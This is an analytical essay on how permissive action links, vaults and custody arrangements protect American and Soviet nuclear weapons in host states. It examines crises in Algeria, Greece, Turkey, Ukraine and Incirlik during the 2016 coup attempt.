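The protection a lock gives depends on who holds its code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. If a distant headquarters did, a host that overran the base would find nobody there who could unlock the weapon. But if the headquarters lost its communications, which the congressional inspectors had found unreliable, it could not release the weapon.

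At the other extreme, the American custodian at the base could hold the code. Wiesner offered this option to reassure anyone who feared delay, because the weapon would be as ready to use as it was without the lock. But much of the existing danger would also remain, since anyone who seized the airfield would find both the lock and a person who could open it.

Two Sandia engineers went to Europe to help military officers devise a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the president's order. The codes had to be held by few enough people to limit the risk of a leak or misuse, but by enough that an enemy could not paralyse the force by killing them. Details of the present system are secret, but its outline is public. The codes that accompany an American president everywhere prove the president's identity but do not unlock the weapons. A crew needs both an authorised order and the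 unlocking code, which are separate messages.

According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, a PAL needs two different codes at nearly the same time so that no one person can arm a weapon, and the military usually changes the codes on a regular schedule. After a change, a host could not use an old code it had learned from a defector.

According to a widely repeated story, the secret code for American missiles in silos at home was 00000000 for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the story confuses PALs with other controls on use. A PAL keeps the weapon itself from arming, while a launch control keeps a missile in its silo or a bomb on its aircraft. The objection is right, and it matters for host states because a launch control is of little use once somebody has carried the weapon away. But the story still shows how an organisation that dislikes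 a lock can install it and then defeat its purpose by choosing a code that everybody knows.

The lock also stops protecting the weapon once someone enters the code. If the United States released the codes early in a crisis to have the weapons ready, an allied pilot on the runway would be in much the same position as in 1960, when no lock would have stopped him from using the weapon. Some later locks let a crew relock the weapon, but this helps only if the people around it are still willing to obey orders.

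### Short codes and limited tries: an illustration

A limit on wrong tries caps the chance that someone guesses the code. As an illustration that does not describe any real lock, suppose a code has *d* digits chosen at random, so there are *N* = 10^*d* possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the code and gets *t* different tries has a *t*/*N* chance of finding it. Without a limit, they would find it after (*N* + 1)/2 tries on average.

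Let each try take ten seconds, and let the limited lock allow ten tries.

| Digits | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries | Average search with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 14 hours |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 58 days |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion | About 158,000 years |

In this example, a four-digit lock with no limit would hold for 14 hours on average, less than a third of the time that evacuating the Jupiter warheads would have taken in 1962. A limit of ten tries changes the position completely, because after the tenth the seizer has a disabled weapon and no amount of patience will help. (A seized computer file is different, since its holder can copy it first and start the count again, which is one of the difficulties with locks for AI models.)

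Giving each bomb its own code also limits how many a host is likely to open. If a host takes twenty bombs with four-digit codes and gets ten tries on each, it has about a 2 per cent chance of opening at least one. The chance is the same if all twenty share a code, because the host can spread 200 different guesses across them, but a correct guess then opens every bomb that the wrong guesses have not already disabled. Wiesner had mentioned using different numbers for different weapons as one way to tighten control, though this would require a more complicated system for sending out the numbers.

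All of this assumes that the seizer has to guess. A bribed or captured official who knows the code makes its length irrelevant.

### Disablement, explosives and vaults

A lock works without anyone present, but the United States also wanted its custodians to be able to act when they saw a seizure coming. In 1961 they were to blow up the weapons in place, or burn them as a last resort. Stevens later watched troops in Europe rehearse this and admired their speed. Afterwards he began to think about the damage to the surroundings, since a weapon that explodes without a nuclear reaction can still scatter plutonium. A custodian might well hesitate to do that on an ally's crowded airbase, and the host would know it.

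Command disablement was meant to be easier to carry out. It lets an authorised person make parts of the weapon inoperable, in some designs without outward violence. This came close to what the State Department's observer had asked for in 1962, but it still depends on someone deciding in time. An officer may hesitate because disabling a bomb during a false alarm would ruin an expensive weapon and insult an ally, but an officer who waits to be certain may no longer be free to act.

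Other protections are designed for accidents but would also matter in a fight over a base. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant pits among them. Insensitive explosive is much less likely than ordinary explosive to go off in a fire, in a crash or when hit by a bullet. The pit is the weapon's nuclear core, and a fire-resistant pit is built to contain its plutonium in a fire. Both features make a firefight around a bomb less likely to contaminate the surrounding area, which gives the owner's forces a little more freedom to fight for the weapon, but neither prevents anyone from taking it.

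The vaults in the floors of aircraft shelters restrict access to the weapons. During the Cold War, airbases kept most of their bombs in a guarded storage area and the rest on alert aircraft. Moving the stored bombs to aircraft and mounting them took a large team several hours, and putting them back took just as long. A bomb in a vault can stay below ground until shortly before a crew needs it, and it never has to cross the base in a convoy.

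Vault storage is much more secure than leaving a live bomb under an allied aircraft with one American beside it. Anyone trying to seize the bombs now has to break into a hardened shelter and then into the vault, and repeat this at another shelter to get more. The vault's walls can delay a raiding party for a time, but the vault is still inside the host's base, so the host government may have much longer to break in.

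### Do locks only buy time?

In 1962, neither Wiesner, in his memorandum to the White House, nor the State Department's observer claimed that a lock would permanently stop determined people who had seized a weapon. Official language stayed cautious long afterwards. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that PALs were meant to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation. Stevens defines command disablement as making parts of a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat".

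Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that experts believed the newest locks would prevent anyone without the code from causing a nuclear explosion, even someone who had seized the weapon and had its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, would disable the weapon until it went back to the factory for reassembly.

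The two views are partly about different machines. The early locks were added to existing weapons, and their designers tried to make the locks hard to reach. In 1961 the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would become useless if tampered with, and Stein and Feaver say the approach had been proven by 1964. Livermore threatened to withdraw from a joint safety report unless it recommended research into tamper-resistance, but the armed forces were slower to want the technology. The government had moved the work to Sandia, where, by Stevens's account, engineers finished their development projects in 1965 and set the technology aside until a customer appeared. Similar technology entered the stockpile in categories D and F.

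For today's bombs, the stronger claim is therefore the more plausible one. With enough time and skill, a seizer can eventually open a locked box, but these may not help if his attempts wreck the contents. The evidence, however, is testimony from people close to the programme, which secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. Stein and Feaver reported their claim as a belief current when they wrote, and it covers only the detonation of the weapon in hand.

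A state that seized a disabled weapon would still have its parts. If an American factory can rebuild such a weapon, a country with comparable factories might eventually do something similar, or use the fissile material in a design of its own. None of the present host states has a nuclear weapons industry, so the delay for them could well run to years, during which the owner and its allies could use every means of pressure they have. Whether a lock makes the weapon useless or only buys time depends mostly on who has taken it. But no lock removes the plutonium and enriched uranium, which would stay usable long after the government that seized them had lost power.

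Even a short delay is useful, because a coup may collapse within a day or loyal troops may retake the base. In 1962, a faction that seized an alert aircraft could have used its bomb almost at once, before Washington understood what was happening. With a lock, the faction has to hold the base, the weapon and enough skilled people for as long as it takes to bypass the lock, while everyone else tries to stop it. That removes most of the military reason for a sudden seizure.

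Locks do not remove the political reason for seizing nuclear weapons. A government holding twenty locked bombs can refuse to return them, threaten to dismantle them in front of cameras, or offer them in exchange for money or recognition. Neither the owner nor neighbouring states can be certain what that government's engineers have managed to do. Ukraine found in the early 1990s that missiles on its territory gave it bargaining power even though Moscow had the codes. Getting the weapons back still requires the holder's consent or enough force to take them, as it did before locks were fitted.

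## Earlier crises in Algeria, Greece, Turkey and Ukraine, 1961 to 2001

According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), which leaves Israel out of its count, four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons have gone through a political crisis that affected the weapons' security or control. Two of the four, France and the Soviet Union, had weapons on territory that was breaking away from them. Greece and Turkey had no nuclear weapons of their own, but they came close to war in 1974 while both hosted American ones. These cases are the closest thing to a test of what happens to nuclear weapons when a host state breaks down or turns against their owner.

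### The generals' revolt in Algiers

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. France governed Algeria, so this was a mutiny rather than a seizure by a foreign host. At Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara, France was preparing its fourth nuclear test. President de Gaulle ordered the test brought forward from 1 May. General Maurice Challe, who led the revolt, telephoned the test commander, General Jean Thiry, and asked him to save the bomb, saying "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Some of the troops at the site openly sympathised with the rebels. Thiry wavered for about a day, then exploded the device at dawn on 25 April, four hours after the revolt had collapsed. It yielded about one kiloton, though its designers had expected at least six.

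Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) traces the popular version of this story, in which France blew up the bomb to keep it from the rebels, to a two-page article of 1968 that relied largely on one anonymous witness. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins once dismissed the story altogether but later wrote a book about the case, described in RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013). Bruno Tertrais, who pieced the events together from memoirs and interviews, thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, while the people at the site really did fear that the device would be captured. The rebels could hardly have used it as a weapon, because the machinery for assembling it was in the test tower, some 50 kilometres from the stores. The technical director worried that the rebels in Algiers would use it as a bargaining chip against Paris.

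### Two hosts on opposite sides, 1974

On 15 July 1974, the military junta in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and five days later Turkey landed troops on the island. Greece and Turkey were both NATO members that hosted American nuclear weapons, including bombs for aircraft flown by their own pilots. The junta fell within days of the landing, so Greece was changing its government in the middle of a crisis with Turkey.

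By the usual account, the Americans unloaded the bombs from Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and moved the warheads of Greek air-defence missiles from their launch sites into storage. Neither host is known to have resisted. Public accounts are not detailed enough to show how long the work took or whether any officer at the bases considered stopping it. Both governments had reason to cooperate, since each would have wanted the other's aircraft unloaded and neither had any use for a nuclear weapon in Cyprus. Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military command that August, but it did so to protest the alliance's failure to stop Turkey.

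The State Department's observer had worried in 1962 about a crisis with the Soviet Union, but the danger in 1974 came from a quarrel between two allies. Many American tactical weapons still had no coded lock at the time. It is reassuring that the custodians were able to remove the bombs, but they had the hosts' consent, so the episode does not show whether they could have removed them without it.

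### Turkey's action against the bases, 1975

In February 1975, after Turkey had used American arms in Cyprus, the United States Congress cut off further supplies. On 24 July, the House of Representatives refused to lift the embargo. The next day Turkey suspended its defence agreement with the United States and put the American installations in the country under Turkish control. It made an exception for Incirlik, which could keep operating for NATO purposes.

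The United States lost mostly intelligence, because the listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests had to stop work. Congress relaxed the embargo that October. The embargo ended in 1978, and the posts reopened. The American nuclear weapons stayed in Turkey and in American custody throughout.

Turkey therefore put pressure on its ally for three years without interfering with the nuclear weapons. It stopped the United States from using sites that American forces relied on every day, and could return them intact once the dispute ended. For a government that expects to stay in the alliance, denying the owner the use of its property is usually better leverage than seizing a weapon.

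### Removing the bombs from Greece

Neither crisis ended nuclear storage in Greece or Turkey. The United States kept custodial units at two Turkish air bases, Akinci and Balikesir, until 1996, when it moved the 20 bombs at each to Incirlik, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent*. It shipped those 40 bombs home around 2005. Akinci later served as a headquarters for the officers who attempted the 2016 coup. The United States removed its bombs from Greece in 2001, 27 years after the Cyprus war. Greek aircraft still have a reserve and contingency role in NATO's nuclear mission, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

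According to the Federation of American Scientists, the withdrawal of US bombs from Greece, and from England about five years later, did not lead other hosts to ask for the same. Defenders of the present arrangement often warn that removing the bombs from one country would have that effect. The Federation's reply is fair, but both withdrawals happened quietly, when the United States was on good terms with the hosts. Nobody knows how the other hosts would react if the United States removed its weapons because it had stopped trusting one of them.

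### The Soviet Union loses the power to withdraw

The Soviet Union had much more trouble removing its weapons, because the territory they were on was about to become several other countries. In the volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais, Nikolai Sokov describes an early warning of this at an airfield near Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan, in January 1990. Nationalists were in revolt against Moscow, and at least three bombers had come to take nuclear weapons to Russia. A crowd of mostly women, children and old men occupied the runway. Then the airmen heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way. The captain of the first bomber fired its cannon into the concrete, tearing a trench closer and closer to the crowd until it scattered, and the bombers took off.

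Sokov got the story from a participant who asked to stay anonymous, and a second source from a different agency confirmed the outline. Other writers report attacks that month on an air-defence unit near Baku and on a naval base. It is unclear whether these were separate incidents or whether the naval base had nuclear weapons.

Moscow responded by withdrawing its tactical weapons, which were designed for use on or near a battlefield, from nearly all the smaller republics. The withdrawal took more than a year and was apparently complete by the spring of 1991, when only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine still had any. That October, two leading Soviet scientists urged President Mikhail Gorbachev to bring the remaining weapons back to Russia too, because nobody could predict what would happen in Ukraine or Kazakhstan. Foreign ministry experts thought this was politically impossible because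 Ukraine rejected any action on the weapons in its territory without its agreement, and the Soviet government did not dare to order a second withdrawal.

Part of the reason was a failed coup in Moscow that August, which showed that codes held in a distant capital are no help if the wrong people take over that capital. The plotters cut Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea, and he was without his portable launch console for about 73 hours. When he dropped out of contact, the system appears to have given full powers to the consoles of the defence minister, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the general staff. They raised the alert level of the nuclear forces for several hours. An airman at a base in the Soviet Far East recalled crews loading nuclear weapons onto their aircraft.

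### What Ukraine had in its hands

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads, those for long-range missiles and bombers, were on Ukrainian territory, along with a few thousand tactical ones. They were there because Ukraine had been part of the state that made them, not because an owner and a host had agreed to it. Ukrainian factories had also built many of the missiles, and Ukraine regarded itself as one of the Soviet Union's heirs, so it had a kind of claim to the weapons that no NATO host has to an American bomb.

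Ukraine's parliament had declared in October 1991 that the country would be non-nuclear and that the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory were there only temporarily. It wanted the weapons destroyed, and until then it wanted a say in whether anyone could fire them from Ukraine. In December, the leaders of the new states agreed to put the strategic forces under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, took over Gorbachev's launch console. He was supposed to consult the presidents of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line before using it, but they had no way to stop him. Officials in Kyiv discussed adding equipment that would block launch orders from Moscow to the missiles in Ukraine.

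Because the joint command answered to all of the presidents, none of them controlled it in practice, and the officers stationed with the weapons had to decide which country they served. Early in 1992, the joint commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, sent a cable ordering troops in Russia to swear allegiance to Russia. It also went to units in Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. General Mikhail Bashkirov, who commanded a division of heavy bombers at Uzin, south of Kyiv, said that he received an order in February to move the bombers to Russia and refused. About half of the division's officers swore allegiance to Ukraine that month.

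On 5 April, President Leonid Kravchuk put all the strategic forces in Ukraine under the administrative command of his defence ministry. Administrative command covers matters such as pay, supplies and appointments, but not the order to fire. By the end of April, however, the officers of all the missile and bomber units had taken the Ukrainian oath. The personnel of two warhead stores at air bases took it in May, and those of the other stores followed by 1993. Sokov describes control at that point as follows.

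| Part of the arsenal | Who controlled it at the end of 1991 | Who controlled it in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, bombers and their crews | The Commonwealth's joint command | Ukraine |
| Warhead stores and their staff | A directorate of the defence ministry in Moscow | Ukraine |
| Codes for arming and launching | Moscow | Moscow |
| Flight data for air-launched cruise missiles | Moscow | Moscow, which reportedly had the data erased before the staff changed sides |

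Ukraine acquired custody of a very large arsenal without using force. The custodians lived in Ukraine, many with their families, and the Soviet Union, which they had sworn to defend, had ceased to exist. The American custodians at a base in Belgium or Italy are foreigners who will go home, so it is hard to imagine them switching their allegiance to the host country. An owner that relied on local staff would face a much greater risk of this.

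### How long operational control would have taken

Ukraine seriously looked into keeping the weapons. In the autumn of 1991, a study centre of its new military staff asked whether the country could take control of them and whether they would deter Russia. It concluded that taking control was possible in principle. Experts in Russia's missile forces agreed and thought Ukraine would need only nine months. Khartron, a research institute in Kharkiv that had designed guidance systems for Soviet missiles, reportedly worked on the problem until about the end of 1992.

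The answer to the question about deterrence was discouraging. The missiles were built to reach the United States and could not hit anything closer than the Ural mountains, so Moscow and the other main targets in European Russia were safe from them. Even to aim at targets beyond the Urals, Ukraine would have had to take over the whole command system and obtain new targeting data. The study advised against trying. Ukraine would also have needed to maintain the warheads and eventually make new ones, and it had no industry for that. Officers of the missile army in Ukraine gave officials from the foreign and defence ministries much the same warning, according to Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador in Kyiv. (There is also an unconfirmed story that a Kharkiv physics institute asked a Russian weapons laboratory for maintenance manuals in December 1991, and that the laboratory sent them as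 a matter of routine.)

There is reason to doubt the nine-month estimate. The missile forces knew the system best, but they served a government that wanted the weapons back and could use an alarming estimate to press the Americans to act faster. Some specialists suspect that Ukrainian engineers had trouble with a feature that let Moscow disable the missiles as well as launch them. The estimate also covers only the ability to fire the existing missiles, which is much less than having a lasting nuclear force.

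Still, the last warheads did not leave Ukraine until June 1996, four and a half years after independence and six times as long as the Russian estimate. If the estimate was even roughly right, the codes could not have kept Ukraine from becoming a nuclear power. They made the attempt slow, expensive and hard to finish before Moscow and Washington noticed, which gave diplomats time to make giving up the weapons more attractive than keeping them.

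### The settlement

The tactical weapons were the first to be removed, and the transfer was already under way when Kravchuk halted it on 23 February 1992, complaining that Russia had not let Ukraine watch the destruction of the warheads. Moscow suspected him of testing how Russia and the United States would react if Ukraine kept some. Russia and Ukraine then agreed that officials from both sides would check each warhead's serial number against the records in Moscow, and the transfer was complete by May. The dispute probably led to better accounting of the warheads. Those from Belarus and Kazakhstan were moved without such checks, and a Russian commission that began work in 1996 had difficulty matching some of the weapons to the records. Its head announced in 2004 that it had eventually succeeded.

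The strategic warheads took much longer. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's parliament held out for better terms. In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed an agreement to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as payment for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay to dismantle the missiles. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

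The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, and Russia broke it by seizing Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had received the reactor fuel and given up the missiles, but the promise to respect Ukraine's borders still depended on Russia's willingness to keep it. Any later holder of another state's weapons is therefore likely to ask for more of what it is promised before giving them up.

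### What possession was worth

No government or faction in any of these crises is known to have used a nuclear weapon that it held or could have reached. That is encouraging, but the cases are few, and in at least two of them much depended on one officer. Thiry might have waited for Challe to win, and the captain at Baku might have hesitated until the armed men arrived.

Ukraine received fuel, money and security assurances in exchange for weapons that it could not fire and that its own experts advised it not to try to keep. Possession therefore gave it bargaining power without operational control. It is harder to say how much Ukraine gained by holding out, because Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their weapons with less resistance and received the same kind of security assurances on the same day. Some of what Ukraine received was evidently available to any of the three that cooperated.

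The three did differ in how seriously others had to take a refusal. Ukraine had one of the largest missile factories in the world and the engineers at Kharkiv, so it could plausibly have made the weapons its own. Kazakhstan had no industry for maintaining warheads or missiles. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, tried to keep the missiles in the country as a Russian base, and Yeltsin signed a statement to that effect. Moscow withdrew the statement because the United States objected strongly and because the plan might have upset the talks with Ukraine. Under that plan, Kazakhstan would have become something close to a host in the NATO sense.

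The United States made clear from the start that it would judge the new states by whether they gave up the weapons, and it had the money to help them do so. Sokov doubts that the next breakup of a nuclear power would go as smoothly, because a state holding the weapons might find a rival patron willing to support it. As an heir to the Soviet Union, Ukraine could also claim that some of the uranium was its own, which made it easier for Russia and the United States to pay for the warheads' return. A NATO host that seized American bombs would instead be demanding a ransom, and its allies would have strong reasons to refuse, if only to discourage other hosts from doing the same.

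## Incirlik during the 2016 coup attempt, and why the bombs stayed

By 2016 the United States kept all its remaining nuclear bombs in Turkey at Incirlik, a Turkish base in the south of the country. Outside analysts estimated that it held about 50, more than any other base in Europe. *39th ABW leadership greets new 10th Tanker Base commander* (Sikorski, 2014), a US Air Force news item, reports that Turkey's 10th Tanker Base Command ran Incirlik with the US 39th Air Base Wing as its partner, and that Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van had just arrived to take charge. Less than two years later, tankers under Van's command refuelled aircraft taking part in a military coup attempt.

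### The night of 15 July

On the evening of Friday, 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Rebel F-16s flew low over Ankara and Istanbul and bombed targets in the capital, including the parliament. The fighters could not stay in the air all night without refuelling, so the plotters needed the tankers at Incirlik. *F-16s were aerially refueled 20 times during the failed coup*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT World, uses radar records to trace three tankers that left the base at 21:45, 21:50 and 04:59 and refuelled F-16s at least 20 times. The last of the three landed at 10:42 on Saturday morning. A fourth tanker was on standby.

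TRT World, which reports that Van gave the order, is a state broadcaster and had an obvious interest in making the case against him. But *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016), which draws on interviews that American personnel gave to two newspapers, also describes a Turkish aircraft leaving Incirlik to refuel the F-16s. Some outlets reported that American tankers also took part, but The Aviationist, a military aviation site, found no sign of this and could confirm only Turkish tankers.

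Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group at the base, still had aircraft over Turkey, Iraq and Syria that night, flying against the jihadist group Islamic State. When the power went out, he was wondering what to do if somebody attacked the base. Generators soon got the control tower working again. At the Pentagon, an official complained that their usual contacts "just aren't picking up the phone".

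On Saturday Turkey closed the airspace and sealed the base for several hours. A Turkish official, quoted by Fortune (2016), said joint operations would continue once the government was sure nobody would use Incirlik for more attacks on civilians or public buildings. Daily Sabah (2017), a pro-government newspaper, also attributed the closure to concern about the F-16s. American flights resumed on Sunday, after what the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016) describes as a 24-hour closure.

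Power took longer to restore, and the base ran on generators until Friday, 22 July. The Irish Times' *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* attributes the cut to the Turkish government. An American sergeant said afterwards that nobody had to ration anything, but an Air Force spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the outage had forced water rationing and slightly reduced the bombing of Islamic State.

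As the coup collapsed, Van walked across the tarmac and asked the Americans for asylum. They reportedly told him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and that they could do nothing for him. The weapons vaults were also on Turkish soil. Turkish police then arrested him. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports that Van and 11 others were arrested, which matches Fortune's count of eleven soldiers and a police officer. Over the next few days, police occasionally drove onto the base to arrest someone else, but they never questioned Americans or searched American facilities.

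### Protests and rumours

A week after the coup attempt, the base was still at Delta, the American military's highest alert level, and its 3,000 American personnel had orders to stay inside the gates. Erdogan's government blamed the coup on Fethullah Gulen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania, and wanted the United States to hand him over. Pro-government newspapers accused Washington of supporting the plot. On 28 July, demonstrators gathered outside Incirlik. General Joseph Votel, the American commander for the Middle East, had said that the arrests of Turkish officers could hamper the war against Islamic State, and on 29 July Erdogan publicly told him to know his place.

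On Saturday night Turkish police in armoured vehicles blocked the way into the base. TASS's *Incirlik Air Base blocked amid rumors of another coup attempt* (2016) cites a claim in the Turkish newspaper *Hurriyet* that about 7,000 personnel had surrounded the base. A Turkish minister called the operation a safety inspection. The US European Command said that police had responded to a small, peaceful protest and that the gate was shut briefly, according to Stars and Stripes' *More protests at Incirlik as US-Turkey tensions ratchet up* (2016).

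The gate closure is well documented, and Turkish police said it lasted two and a half hours. The figure of 7,000 comes from one newspaper, and nothing supports the rumour of a second coup. Even so, the Turkish authorities, who had already cut the base off by air, showed that they could also cut it off by road within an evening.

Another rumour was that the United States had removed its bombs after the coup attempt, in one version to Romania. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* still lists the removal as unconfirmed. In 2019 Hans Kristensen, who leads nuclear research at the Federation of American Scientists, said all these stories were wrong. He said sources at the US Air Force's European headquarters had told journalist William Arkin that the weapons were still there. The Pentagon neither confirms nor denies where its nuclear weapons are, so it cannot easily refute a false report that it has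 moved them.

No published account has anyone, rebel or loyal, trying to enter the part of the base where the bombs were.

### From the fence to a usable bomb

The bombs at Incirlik had far better protection than the lone custodian with a pistol had provided in 1962. They were inside a separate zone about a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. Woolf (2016) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for the US Congress, that after an upgrade in 2015 the zone reportedly had a double fence, lighting, cameras and intrusion sensors. Kristensen estimated that the American security squadron had about 130 people assigned only to defending the weapons. Other American troops at the base could have helped them.

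It is less clear who controls the boundary of the zone. Woolf says American forces are responsible for security there. In *Warning Bells Around Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, written within days of the coup attempt, Lunn says that at European storage sites in general, the host country is responsible for the fences, the monitors and access to the sites, while the US Air Force keeps custody of the weapons and maintains the vaults. At Incirlik, satellite photographs from 2019 show American guards and armoured vehicles around the zone's gate during what was probably a weapons movement or an exercise.

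The fence enclosed 21 aircraft shelters with vaults, which had room for 84 bombs in total. Fifty bombs meant two or three in each vault. Anyone who opened a vault would still have had to move a heavy bomb nearly 12 feet long without the proper equipment.

Each bomb also had a permissive action link, which prevented arming without a code. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* reports that sensors also prevented arming unless the bomb passed through the expected altitude and speed. Someone who seized a bomb and had the code would still have needed to drop it from an aircraft or defeat the sensors.

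The United States had no aircraft at Incirlik that could deliver the weapons. Sources disagree about whether Turkish aircraft could. walberque, in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, says that Turkey left the mission in 1995, but Kristensen cites a 2010 US Air Force statement to Congress that Turkish F-16s were still part of it. Both may be partly right, since Turkish jets could have kept some nuclear equipment and a role on paper after the United States withdrew the bombs meant for them. In any case, the aircraft that Van commanded were tankers. To deliver a bomb as its designers intended, the plotters would have had to fly in a suitable F-16, defeat the American guards, open a vault, load the weapon and obtain the code while fighting for control of Ankara.

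Until 1996, the United States kept 20 bombs at Akinci, the base that the plotters used as a headquarters in 2016. If the coup attempt had come twenty years earlier, the plotters might have had less distance to travel to reach them. Moving the bombs to Incirlik may have protected them more in 2016 than the fences built the year before.

### Mutineers, terrorists and the host government

Much of the alarm after the coup attempt treated three dangers as one, though they call for different protections. One was mutiny. Van's authority gave the plotters the use of the runway, fuel and tankers, but they had only hours. They wanted the tankers. A locked bomb would have been little help in taking Ankara, though they might have bargained with it after they lost, as the technical director at Reggan feared in 1961. Vaults and locks work well against mutineers like these, because they had no time to open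 them and the Turkish government would have wanted the Americans to hold out.

Terrorists were a separate worry. Islamic State held territory a little over 100 miles away, and in March 2016 the Pentagon had reportedly ordered military families out of southern Turkey. To steal a bomb, a terrorist group would have had to carry it away while Turkish and American forces hunted for it. It had a better chance of blowing up a weapon where it lay, which could scatter plutonium, or of getting inside the fence. Lunn cites a 2011 warning by former NATO officials, including an American general who had commanded the wing at Incirlik, that a break-in would have severe political consequences even if the attackers never reached a weapon. Arms Control Wonk's *Bombspotting* collects posts about a mild example from 2010, when Belgian peace activists got inside the wire at Kleine Brogel. A Belgian military spokesperson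 replied that they had been among the wrong shelters, which revealed where the weapons were kept.

The Turkish government had the least reason to seize the bombs, but it was best able to do so. It had the second-largest army in NATO, it controlled the roads and the airspace, and it could wait. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and President Gerald Ford had already discussed the fear that Turkish troops would reach the weapons in 1975, during the dispute over the arms embargo, according to i24NEWS. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that the American officer on the spot had authority to open fire.

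Woolf explains that the safety and control features are meant to delay an intruder until security forces can defeat the threat and restore control. This is a good plan against terrorists, because Turkish troops would help, and a reasonable one against mutineers if most of the army stays loyal. It is a poor plan against the Turkish government, because American reinforcements would have to fly through Turkish-controlled airspace and land on a Turkish runway, so the delay would mostly give diplomats time to negotiate.

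### The case for moving the bombs, and the replies

The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, published the best-known criticism that August. DW's *Removing nukes from Turkey* (2016) quotes its conclusion that keeping the bombs at Incirlik "raises serious risks of their seizure by terrorists and other hostile forces". The report said it was unanswerable whether the United States could have kept control of them in a long civil conflict. Laicie Heeley, who co-wrote the report, told DW that there were many safeguards, but that the bombs had too little military value to justify even the remaining risk. The report also criticised the cost of modernising the B61, so its case for removing the bombs rested on budget as well as security.

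Kristensen argued, on different grounds, that conditions at the base no longer met the standards the United States should have for storing nuclear weapons. Turkey had just had a military coup attempt, and it faced violence inside its borders and a war next door. No other host in Europe faced comparable conditions. On this view, the site had failed as a place to store the weapons even though nobody tried to reach the vaults in July, because its security depended on luck.

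Eric Schlosser, who had written a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons, made the strongest claims about the technical danger. Two days after the coup attempt began, he wrote in the *New Yorker* that someone with the right tools and training could open a vault and get past a bomb's lock within a few hours, and that an explosive placed on top of a vault could spread radioactive material almost at once.

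Retired officials were much calmer. Wesley Clark, a former supreme commander of NATO, told the Los Angeles Times that the bombs were "very secure" and that anyone who captured one would have something like a block of concrete. Eric Edelman, a former ambassador to Turkey, was not immediately concerned about them, though he worried that Erdogan's purge had left junior officers running the Turkish military. According to Woolf, most experts agreed that American forces would probably stop most attempts to reach the weapons. Some thought that a determined group with inside help might eventually get past a lock, but it would have to do so while American and NATO forces used every means to recover the bomb.

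Robert Peurifoy, who designed the first such controls for weapons in Europe, disagreed with Clark. He thought the locks would only delay a terrorist, and that if the United States lost custody of a bomb, it should expect a nuclear explosion, perhaps not overnight but before long. Peurifoy knew much more about locks than Clark did, but he had retired, and the locks of 2016 were much better than his first ones. A terrorist group would also have found it hard to keep a stolen bomb long enough to work on it.

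Clark was less convincing when he added that the United States could get the weapons out quickly if things deteriorated. During the coup attempt in July, Turkey closed the airspace for a day. The closure was aimed at the plotters, but it would also have stopped an American transport plane. A quick evacuation requires the host's consent, which a host about to seize the weapons will not give.

The officials were right that the bombs were not in immediate danger in July 2016, but the critics had the better case on whether to leave them there. Even Aaron Stein of the Atlantic Council, who saw no way of getting them out, called the bombs in Turkey "entirely symbolic". A symbol can matter to an ally that feels exposed, and NATO's newer members in eastern Europe did worry about any withdrawal. But those members wanted an American commitment to defend them, and bombs at a base without aircraft to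 carry them were an awkward way to show it.

### What would settle the argument

Much of the disagreement is about facts that somebody in the US government knows. The most useful of these would be results from tests where specialists try to open a vault and defeat a modern lock. If a skilled team needs months, or always wrecks the bomb, Clark is right and Schlosser greatly overstated the danger. If it needs hours, the bombs were safe in July only because nobody tried.

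The American security squadron's log for the night of 15 July would also help. It would show whether any Turkish unit came near the inner fence, whether the guards could reach their commanders while the power was out, and what orders the guards had if Van's men asked to come in. Reports from the 2014 and 2017 inspections would help too, since those inspections reportedly included emergency evacuation drills. A fast drill time would mean little, though, if the planners assumed that Turkey would keep the runway open.

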